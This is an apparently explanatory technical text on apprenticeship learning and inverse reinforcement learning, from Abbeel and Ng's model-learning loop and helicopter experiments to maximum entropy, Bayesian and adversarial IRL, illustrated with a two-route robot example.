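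To turn this into a guarantee, Abbeel and Ng need to know how much an error in $\hat T$ can distort the value of a policy. Let $U_M(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real MDP and $U_{\hat M}(\pi)$ its expected total reward in the estimated one, with every reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Suppose $\hat T$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on some set of state-action pairs, and $\pi$ stays inside that set for a whole run with probability at least $1-\eta$. Then, by the simulation lemma,

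$$\left|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)\right| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

The first term accounts for small errors inside the set. At each of $H$ steps, the model misplaces at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability, and each such error can reduce later rewards by up to about $H R_{\max}$ in total. The second term accounts for runs that leave the set, since the model may be completely wrong outside it.

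With $H = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, each term is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2 out of a possible total of about 10. With $H = 100$ and the other values unchanged, the bound is 10 + 1 = 11 out of about 100. The first term grows quadratically in $H$ for the same reason as the classic bound for behavioural cloning.

The proof that the algorithm stops relies on the model being accurate wherever the teacher often goes. Given enough demonstrations, the model's estimate of the teacher's value is therefore accurate, and Abbeel and Ng show that later data cannot undo this. Suppose the computed policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real system. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the computed policy's estimated value must be at least about as high as the teacher's. Since the estimate for the teacher is accurate, the estimate for the computed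 policy must be too high. By the simulation lemma, that can only happen if the policy is reasonably likely to visit badly modelled state-action pairs. Each visit to such a pair improves its estimate, so a pair can stay badly modelled for only a limited number of visits, and the computed policy must eventually stop doing clearly worse than the teacher.

The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy satisfies

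$$U_M(\pi) \ge U_M(\pi_T) - \alpha$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy. The numbers of demonstrations, test runs and rounds that suffice are all polynomial in the size of the problem, $H$, $R_{\max}$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\delta$. Polynomial doesn't mean small. For ten states, four actions, ten steps, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the paper's formula asks for over 30 trillion demonstrations. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why the loop works than as advice on how much data to collect.

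### A bad teacher can be enough

The theorem doesn't require a good teacher, but it only guarantees performance close to the teacher's. The algorithm can do better than a clumsy teacher because it doesn't copy the teacher's choices. Abbeel and Ng note that their proof only requires an initial model that is accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones would provide this, and so would bad ones alone if they visit good parts of the state space.

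An operator who makes mistakes on both routes still shows how the robot behaves on each, so the planner can choose the better one. Estimating $T$ requires knowing only what happened after those mistakes, whereas inferring rewards would require deciding what the mistakes imply about the operator's preferences.

A perfectly consistent expert can be less useful than one whose choices vary. Suppose the extra penalty $d$ for the dark cell is zero, but the operator always takes the long route, so the log contains no data about the dark cell. If the planner assumes the worst about untried moves, it will also choose the long route. This satisfies the guarantee, but the learner only matches the operator's −4 when −2 was available.

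The original algorithm takes all its demonstrations at the start. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, let the teacher give a demonstration after the learner has done badly, beginning from the same starting state. For example, a lock with 20 two-way switches has over a million settings, and a learner on its own may have to try most of them, but one demonstration reveals the combination.

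A learner that never explores can also need too many demonstrations. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison point out in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* that in an ordinary finite MDP, the number needed may grow with the number of states times the number of actions, even though the learner could have learned everything by exploring. In their version, the learner reports how much reward it expects, and the teacher demonstrates only if this is clearly less than the teacher would get. An overconfident learner gets no demonstration because it will correct itself after it acts and fails.

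### What the theorem takes for granted

Abbeel and Ng assume a known reward function. An observer with only a log of behaviour has to infer one, and the algorithm will not detect a mistake in it, because step 5 measures success with the same rewards. Abbeel and Ng also assume that every trial starts from the same distribution of states, so with a real robot somebody has to put the objects back before each trial.

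More worryingly, nothing in the algorithm limits the damage a test run can do. The planner searches for the policy that the model rates highest, so it tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates. Abbeel and Ng respond that, in practice, policies that try to do the task well tend to be gentler than policies that explore. None of the dozens they flew deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as their pilot had. Their experience is reassuring for helicopters with a good initial model, but the theorem does not guarantee that test runs will be safe.

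The planner also has to find a nearly optimal policy for the fitted model, which is easy in a small grid and hard for most robots. A short commentary on the paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, raises a concern about this "double approximation", in which an approximate policy rests on an approximate model. The fitted equation must also be able to represent the real system. If it can't, more data will not make the model accurate, and the argument that failures must end no longer applies. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng later proposed a method for working with such inaccurate models, summarised on a Stanford University project page. It uses real trials to measure how well the current policy performs, and uses the model only to find small changes to that policy.

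### The helicopter experiments

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used the algorithm on a competition model helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They wanted the helicopter to do flips, rolls and "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the body steeply tilted.

For the flips and rolls, they fitted the model to five minutes of flight in which the pilot performed neither manoeuvre. He stayed upright, because the sensors were much less accurate upside down, and swept each of the four controls through a range of frequencies. The sweeps gave the regression the varied commands that smooth, purposeful flying would have lacked.

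A flip nevertheless takes the helicopter through orientations that appear nowhere in the data. The model could still predict the helicopter's motion there because physical knowledge was built into its form. It predicts accelerations along the helicopter's own axes, and once gravity is subtracted, the forces on the helicopter do not depend on its orientation.

The first fitted model was good enough for flips and rolls. Modelling funnels also required recordings of the pilot flying them, then two more rounds of testing and refitting. The helicopter flew twelve circuits of a tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

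These results support the loop, with some qualifications. The team adjusted the 24 reward weights by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, because the weights from an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm were often unsafe to fly. For flips and rolls, the planner at first failed to converge, so the team had to start it on an artificially easy model and gradually change that into the real one. The team also didn't compare the loop with a different way of collecting data, so the experiments don't show how much the loop contributed.

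In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later found that a single equation fitted to 20 minutes of flight sometimes mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3g in aggressive manoeuvres. They attributed the errors mainly to the state description, which left out the air that the rotor had already set in motion. For each manoeuvre, the pilot flew about ten demonstrations, and they used roughly the best five to infer his intended path and correct the model along it. After each unsatisfactory autonomous flight, they refitted the model with the new data. With this method, they could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the helicopter often flew it better than the pilot.

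### World models learned from teleoperated video

Since about 2025, much of the work on transition models for robots has used video. An action-conditioned world model is a neural network that takes camera images and a sequence of commands and generates the frames that should follow. Researchers can then train a policy inside the model. The model has no simple equation to extend its predictions beyond the training data, so the coverage of that data matters even more than it did for the helicopter.

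Because the training data are mostly successful demonstrations, models are poor at predicting what happens when a grasp goes wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of them slightly misplaced or mistimed, so that the gripper pushed or tipped the object. They compared each model with a baseline that predicts no movement at all. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The simulated images may explain some of this error, since the models had learned largely from real footage. They can't explain all of it, because three of the models predicted the gripper's motion much better than the baseline did.

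The same team trained three of the models further on simulated attempts, nearly half of which failed, with additional training signals for the object's position and surface. One model's error in object motion fell by 28.2%, but another's rose from 9.57 to 11.62, so adding failed attempts doesn't reliably improve every model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six models on simulated expert trajectories and found that all six performed worse when given commands that the robot could carry out but the expert had not chosen. Sometimes the image broke down, and sometimes the video looked convincing but the arm in it did not move as commanded. Training on a wider range of actions, for the same number of updates, lowered each model's average error by 19% to 48%.

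The most direct way to improve coverage is to try different actions from the same state. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation by restoring a saved state and running alternative commands from it. The test was to predict which of 16 outcomes, all from the same starting state, a given command sequence would produce. A model trained only on demonstrations was right 21.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for one also trained on the alternatives. On four new tasks, robots using an inverse dynamics model that was also trained on the alternatives succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 21.5% when it was trained only on demonstrations. Nobody can restore a real kitchen so exactly, so a real robot has to get its variety from separate attempts.

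Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *VLAW*, with a loop much like Abbeel and Ng's. They began with *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 95,599 recordings of robot arms, about 19,000 of them failures. When they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations of new tasks, it was far too optimistic, predicting success in 11 of 20 real clips where the robot failed. After they added the policy's own attempts to the training data, it made that mistake in only one of the 20, though it missed 4 of 30 real successes instead of 2. The second model had more data as well as more varied data, but extra examples of success alone would hardly have taught it to recognise failures.

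Such optimism matters because the policy learns from runs that succeed inside the model. On these clips, 28% of the successes the first model predicted were really failures, compared with 4% for the second. After two rounds, the policy's success rate on the real robot was 39.2 percentage points higher than at the start, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points to the generated runs. Each round took 50 real attempts per task type, with someone resetting the scene and recording whether the robot succeeded.

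## Estimating what the demonstrator is pursuing

An observer that knows how the robot responds still has to find out what the operator wanted. In standard IRL, the observer knows the rest of the MDP and looks for the reward function $R$ that best explains the demonstrated runs. In the two-route example, only *d*, the extra penalty for the dark cell, is unknown.

The methods differ mainly in how the observer thinks the operator's choices follow from rewards, and the best explanation depends on that. All of the methods assume that the operator plans with the same transition model as the observer.

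### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell present some of the earliest algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal and ask which reward functions would make its policy at least as good as any other.

Let rewards depend only on the state, so that $R$ is a list with one number per state. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, the Bellman equation for that policy is $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, which gives

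$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

The demonstrator's action in each state has to lead to at least as much future value as any alternative. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does there, so it cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows in a few lines. For every action $a$ this leaves

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0$$

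where $P_a$ is the transition matrix for taking $a$ everywhere. These inequalities are linear in $R$, so a computer can search the permitted reward functions efficiently. Unfortunately, they always permit a reward of zero in every state, because every policy is optimal when nothing matters.

Ng and Russell therefore add a preference for reward functions that make the demonstrator's choices stand out. Hussein, Begum and Petrik, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, write the resulting problem as

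$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big) V^\pi \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

subject to the inequalities above and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of each reward. The first term adds up the gaps between the demonstrator's action and the next best one. The second penalises large rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

If the operator in the two-route example always took the long route, exact optimality would require $-4 \ge -(2+d)$, so the observer would learn only that *d* is at least 2. The extra terms then narrow this range to a single value, which depends on the observer's own settings. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the benefit of widening the gap exceeds the penalty, so the answer is the largest *d* the limit allows. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the answer is 2.

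The real operator took both routes. Both can be optimal only if they tie, so *d* must be exactly 2, whether the operator took the long route in one run out of ten or in nine. The method fails if the record contains even one clear mistake. If the operator had once taken a third route of six lit moves, no value of *d* would make every run optimal.

### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

A learner that only has to perform as well as the operator may not need the right reward function. This is the idea behind the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published a year before their loop for learning dynamics. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy is then

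$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$, the policy's feature expectations, is the average amount of each feature the policy collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

The two features are the number of moves and the number of entries into the dark cell. The long route has feature values (4, 0) and the short route has (2, 1), so the operator's average over ten runs is (3.6, 0.2). A learner that takes the long route with probability 0.8 has the same average. Both therefore earn −3.6 − 0.2*d* on average, and this equality holds for any *d*, so the learner can match the operator's reward without knowing *d*.

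In larger problems the learner has to search for a matching policy:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

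The algorithm returns a collection of policies. A person can try them and choose one, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

Suppose the first policy in the two-route example is the short route. The operator's features differ from it by (1.6, −0.8), so the widest margin comes from weights in the ratio 2 to −1. These weights penalise the dark cell but reward every move, whereas the true reward function penalises moves. The best policy under them is the long route. The operator's average features lie on the line between those of the two policies in the collection, so no weights score the operator above both, and the algorithm stops. A mixture of 80% long and 20% short matches the operator's average features exactly, although the only reward function the algorithm inferred was wrong.

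The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ matches the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$ to within $\epsilon$, and the absolute values of the true weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1, then

$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \right| \ \le\ \lVert w^* \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \ \le\ \epsilon$$

The learner's performance under the true reward is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

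The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal for this to work, but the mixture copies its mistakes. If *d* is really 10, the learner still drives through the dark cell on one run in five. One of the two pure routes in the collection is always at least as good as the mixture, but someone has to know which one to pick.

The algorithm needs a number of rounds of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$, and

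$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 12,000 runs, to get within 1 of a demonstrator who can earn at most 10. The useful part of the formula is what it leaves out. The number of demonstrations depends on the number of features, not on the number of states.

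In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 × 128 cells, where 30% of moves went in a random direction and a few of the 64 regions carried rewards. A handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. Three simple forms of cloning needed far more or never reached that level. The comparison favours IRL somewhat, because the learner had the true transition model and its features matched the layout of the rewards. One of the clones also acted at random in any cell the expert had not visited, and the other two had to use the same action probabilities throughout a region, though the expert did not.

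In one test, a demonstrator drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In the politest style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right-hand lane and the learner 60.4%, and the learner almost never hit anything. In the nasty style, which aimed to hit as many other cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with another car 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. The test shows similar behaviour but cannot show equal value, because nobody had specified a true reward for these styles. A person chose the final policy for each style from those the algorithm had produced.

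### A probability for every reward function

The ten runs are evidence about *d*, and more runs would be stronger evidence, but neither method so far reports how sure the observer should be. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give every reward function a probability. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ and updates it with softmax choice, using the optimal Q-function for each candidate reward:

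$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \ \propto\ P(R) \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a'; R)}}$$

They assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward rather than explore, and that its policy doesn't change. The demonstrator may make mistakes, as long as bad mistakes are rarer than small ones.

In the two-route example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the long route is $p = 1/(1+e^{2-d})$, and the probability of eight long runs and two short ones is proportional to $p^8(1-p)^2$. This is highest at $p = 0.8$, so the single best estimate is the same as in the shared-control example:

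$$d = 2 + \ln 4 \approx 3.39$$

The estimate is higher than the 2 that exact optimality required because the operator's two short runs now count as mistakes. An observer that starts by treating every *d* from 0 to 10 as equally likely ends with an average of about 3.6 and a 95% range from 2.1 to 5.5, so the estimate is far from certain. Other values of $\beta$ would also change it.

The learner can plan once for the average reward function instead of planning separately for each candidate. For any fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards, so the policy's average value over all the candidate reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the best starting policy is the one that is optimal for this average. Here that policy always takes the long route, which has a value of −4, because the short route has an expected value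 of about −5.6. There is a 2% chance that *d* is below 2, which would make the long route the wrong choice.

The prior can encode other knowledge about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero when only a few states matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range for tasks with a goal. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. It assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows the whole policy, and it returns the single most probable reward function under the first kind of prior.

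With many states, nobody can write down the whole distribution, so their algorithm samples from it. It moves through a grid of reward functions in small steps, always accepting a step to a more probable reward function and sometimes to a less probable one. Each step in principle requires solving a new MDP, but the algorithm avoids most of that work by keeping the current optimal policy and correcting it only when the new rewards make another action better. They prove that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior, but the proof covers a simplified version of the problem because it treats the softmax denominator, which changes with $R$, as a constant.

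Their demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's did. But it hasn't scaled well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that it had worked only in fairly simple settings such as small, discrete MDPs.

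### A probability for every route

Many different policies can match a demonstrator's features, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that commits itself least. Of all the probability distributions over complete paths $\zeta$ that match the demonstrator's average features, they take the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$. If every action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

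$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the path. The numbers $\theta$ enter the problem as a device for enforcing the match, but they act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The result is softmax choice with $\beta = 1$, applied to whole paths.

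To find $\theta$, the observer guesses some weights, computes how often the model would visit each state, and compares the model's average features with the demonstrator's. The difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the record, so the observer moves the weights in that direction and repeats. Starting at *d* = 2, the model predicts entering the dark cell on half the runs. The operator entered it on only a fifth, so the penalty has to go up. At *d* = 3 the model predicts 27%, and at 3.39 it predicts 20% and the search ends. The resulting policy is the same 80–20 mixture that feature matching produced, but it now comes from a single reward function.

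Softmax over paths can differ from softmax over actions when a run involves several choices. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Applying softmax to $Q^*$ at each junction gives the separate road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while softmax over paths gives each road a third. An observer using the action model could therefore mistake an effect of the road layout for the demonstrator's preference.

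The method was tested on 12 weeks of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. Each model was trained on a fifth of the trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining trips from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
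| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on $Q^*$ at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The margins are modest, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already achieves most of the accuracy. The maximum entropy model also assigned better probabilities, giving a typical recorded route nearly three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model gave it. Better probabilities matter to an observer who has to prepare for several things the driver might do.

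### When outcomes are random

A road network is nearly deterministic, but a robot's wheels slip and its grasps fail. To account for random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies the probability of each path by the transition probabilities along it. This approximation is meant for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. When chance matters more, it treats random outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them.

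For example, suppose the dark cell itself has no penalty, but the robot hits something in it half the time, at a penalty of 100. The long route is still worth −4. The short route is worth −2 or −102 with equal probability, or −52 on average, so a sensible operator avoids it. The approximate model gives the long route a weight of $e^{-4}$, the short route without a collision $0.5e^{-2}$, and the short route with a collision almost nothing. It therefore predicts that the operator will take the short route 79% of the time. Gleave and Toyer use a similar shortcut to show how the method produces risk-seeking behaviour.

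This error distorts the reward that an observer infers. Suppose the observer doesn't know the collision penalty and sees the operator take the long route in the usual eight runs out of ten. However large a penalty the observer tries, the short run that avoids a collision by luck keeps its weight, so the model never assigns the long route a probability above 21%, and no penalty can explain what the operator did.

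Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix this by changing what they maximise. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, which gives the model a reason to seek out uncertain outcomes. They use the causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each given what the agent has seen by then:

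$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Maximising it while matching the demonstrator's features leads to the soft Bellman equations

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

and the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. In the earlier approximation, the sum over next states is $\log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$, which lets one very good outcome outweigh any number of bad ones. The causal version takes a plain average. An unknown collision penalty *c* then makes the short route worth −2 − *c*/2, and eight long runs in ten give *c*/2 − 2 = ln 4, or *c* ≈ 6.8.

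As before, the observer searches for $\theta$ by solving the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computing the average features of the resulting policy, adjusting the weights by the difference from the demonstrator's average features, and repeating. Gleave and Toyer show that, given enough demonstrations, this is the same as choosing the weights that make the record most probable. Maximising the probability of the record also works when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, although the argument from feature matching no longer applies.

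The method assumes that the demonstrator pursues reward but chooses with some randomness, so every action has a nonzero probability and a mistake no longer rules out every sensible reward. Among all predictors that use only the dynamics and the demonstrator's average features, it also has the smallest worst-case log loss.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering and recorded five poor flights of 100 steps each. A maximum-margin method learned a cost function from these flights, but the optimal controller for that cost function did badly because no optimal flight has the features of a noisy one. The optimal controller for the cost function learned with maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations, as measured by the original cost function.

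That improvement came from separating the operator's goal from the operator's noise. The learned policy would have reproduced the wobbling, but the helicopter improved when it acted optimally on the learned cost. The mistakes in this test were random noise around a good controller, which is close to what the method assumes. An operator with a consistent bad habit would be a harder case.

### From small models to robots

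Each adjustment of the weights requires solving the soft Bellman equations again, which is too slow for a robot with continuous positions and camera images. For a reward function $r_\theta$ with any adjustable parameters, the gradient that drives the search is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

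The demonstrations supply the first term, but the second requires runs of $\pi_\theta$, the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Guided cost learning, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, instead takes runs from a substitute policy that takes less compute to obtain, and gives more weight to those that $\pi_\theta$ would have been more likely to produce. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning bring the substitute policy closer to $\pi_\theta$.

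Adversarial IRL replaces the weighting with a contest between two networks. One is the policy $\pi$. The other is a classifier that looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Training the classifier adjusts $f$. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to behave in ways the classifier labels as the demonstrator's, using the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This method is closer to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm than it looks. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward guess in that algorithm's second step as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far.

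If training succeeds completely, the learned policy equals the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, and $f$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. In the example, $f$ would be ln 0.8 for the long route and ln 0.2 for the short one. The difference is again ln 4, but neither value is a penalty for the dark cell, and neither would help with replanning if the lit corridor became longer. Deriving a reward from $f$ that still applies when the environment changes requires further assumptions, and Gleave and Toyer note that many of the method's key results hold only for deterministic dynamics.

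These methods have worked on simulated continuous-control tasks, and adversarial IRL has also worked on some Atari games, but the scores can overstate how much the learner inferred from the demonstrator. Many simulated tasks end a run when the robot falls over. In one task with a hopping robot, a fixed positive reward for every step until the run ends is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour without learning anything from the demonstrator. Scores can instead be too low in a task that ends at a goal. If the network can output only positive rewards, the learner collects the most reward by never reaching the goal. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on runs of fixed length, which removes both effects.

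Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL both let the learner act between updates. Offline IRL has only a fixed log, so it has to compute the second term of the gradient from a transition model, often one fitted to the same log. Errors in that model then cause errors in the estimated reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot slips on half its attempts to enter the dark cell. The short route then appears to take three moves on average instead of two. The observer attributes part of the operator's reluctance to the extra move, and the estimate of *d* falls from 3.39 to 2.39.

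Hussein and colleagues applied IRL to a teleoperated robot. The robot played a teacher who greets a student or asks the name of an object. It could give a command or a prompt, reward the student, or end the session, and it had to infer from speech, gaze and gestures whether the student was complying. Six college students took part, producing 189 recordings of the greeting lesson and 165 of the naming lesson.

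Before any rewards were learned, planning with three hand-written reward functions produced policies that agreed with the demonstrator 75%, 85% and 91% of the time, assuming perfect perception. The worst reward function was the most natural one to write. It gave 1 for ending the lesson correctly and 0 for everything else, and its policy never prompted the student. The best used penalties as large as 60, which would be hard to guess at the first attempt.

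They then treated the student's state as if it were visible, learned rewards with ordinary MDP methods, and put those rewards back into the partially observable problem. They report that the resulting policies mimicked the demonstrator well and did better than policies from an existing IRL method for partially observable problems. However, the lesson has only two hidden states and four actions, which is small enough for the simplest IRL methods, and its results provide little evidence about how IRL would compare with cloning on a robot arm.

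## What it means to assume a nearly optimal demonstrator

Every IRL method assumes some link between what demonstrators do and what they want. Without one, we can't infer anything about the dark cell from the ten runs. The operator may have been avoiding it, or may have been trying to reach it and failing eight times out of ten. Softmax choice can describe the failing operator if β is negative. With β = −1, the model fits the ten runs best at *d* = 2 − ln 4 ≈ 0.61, and it fits them exactly as well as it does with β = 1 and *d* ≈ 3.39.

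Researchers have good reason not to treat the operator as failing at the task. Employers train their operators and review their recordings, so the recorded behaviour has at least some connection with the task. Calling the operator "nearly optimal" expresses that connection mathematically, but the phrase can refer to several different assumptions.

### Five meanings of "nearly optimal"

| Assumption | Requirement | Estimate of *d* from the ten runs | A case that breaks it |
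|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | Every recorded action has the highest $Q^*$ | Exactly 2 | One wrong turn |
| Optimal with random slips | The best action with probability $1-q$, otherwise any action at random | Anything above 2 | The same mistake on every run |
| Better on average than an alternative $\pi_0$ | $V^{\pi_E} \ge V^{\pi_0}$ | At least 2, if $\pi_0$ tosses a coin | An alternative that beats the operator |
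| Good enough | $V^* - V^{\pi_E} \le \varepsilon$ | About 1.4 to 4.5, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | An operator who loses more than $\varepsilon$ |
| Optimal for a different objective | Every recorded action has the highest Q under the operator's own reward $R'$ | Exactly 2, but for the operator's own dislike of the dark | An aim that changes from run to run |

In the random-slip model, the operator takes the better route with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise tosses a coin. If the long route is better, the operator takes it with probability 1 − *q*/2, and *q* = 0.4 fits the record. Every *d* above 2 then fits equally well, because the model makes large mistakes as likely as small ones. Softmax choice makes larger mistakes rarer, so it can give a single estimate of *d* from the same ten runs.

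Whether the operator beats an alternative policy depends on which alternative the observer picks. The operator earns −3.6 − 0.2*d* on average. A robot that tossed a coin at the start would earn −3 − 0.5*d*, so the operator beats it only if *d* is above 2. A robot that always took the long route would earn −4, which the operator beats only if *d* is below 2. Some methods instead compare the demonstrations with each other. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the observer in these methods learns the reward mainly from a ranking of the demonstrations.

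Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the "good enough" assumption and collect every reward function under which each demonstrator loses at most a stated amount ε. In the example, the operator loses 0.2*d* − 0.4 per run if *d* is above 2, and 1.6 − 0.8*d* if it is below. Setting ε to 0.5 therefore admits values of *d* from about 1.4 to 4.5, and setting it to 1 admits values from 0.75 to 7.

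Adding operators can only narrow the range. Suppose a colleague takes each route half the time and also loses at most 0.5. Then *d* must lie between 1 and 3, since someone who does well while entering the dark cell on half the runs can't be losing much by it. Combined with the first operator's runs, this narrows the range to about 1.4 to 3. But the allowance has to be right. If *d* is really 10, the first operator loses 1.6 per run, and an observer who allows only 0.5 rules out the true value.

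### How the assumed reliability changes the reward

Under softmax choice, the ten runs determine only the product β(*d* − 2), which equals ln 4. So

$$d = 2 + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

The estimate of 3.39 assumes β = 1. An observer who thinks the operator is less reliable, with β = 0.5, gets *d* ≈ 4.77, because an unreliable operator would choose the long route this often only if the dark cell were very bad. With β = 2, the estimate is *d* ≈ 2.69. As β grows, the estimate approaches 2, the value under exact optimality.

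On the existing map, these differences don't affect what a learner does when it takes over the controls. Every estimate of *d* is above 2, so the learner takes the long route. But if somebody blocks part of the lit corridor and the long route grows to 6 moves, the detour is worthwhile only when *d* is above 4. A learner that assumed β = 0.5 still takes the long route, while one that assumed β = 2 drives through the dark.

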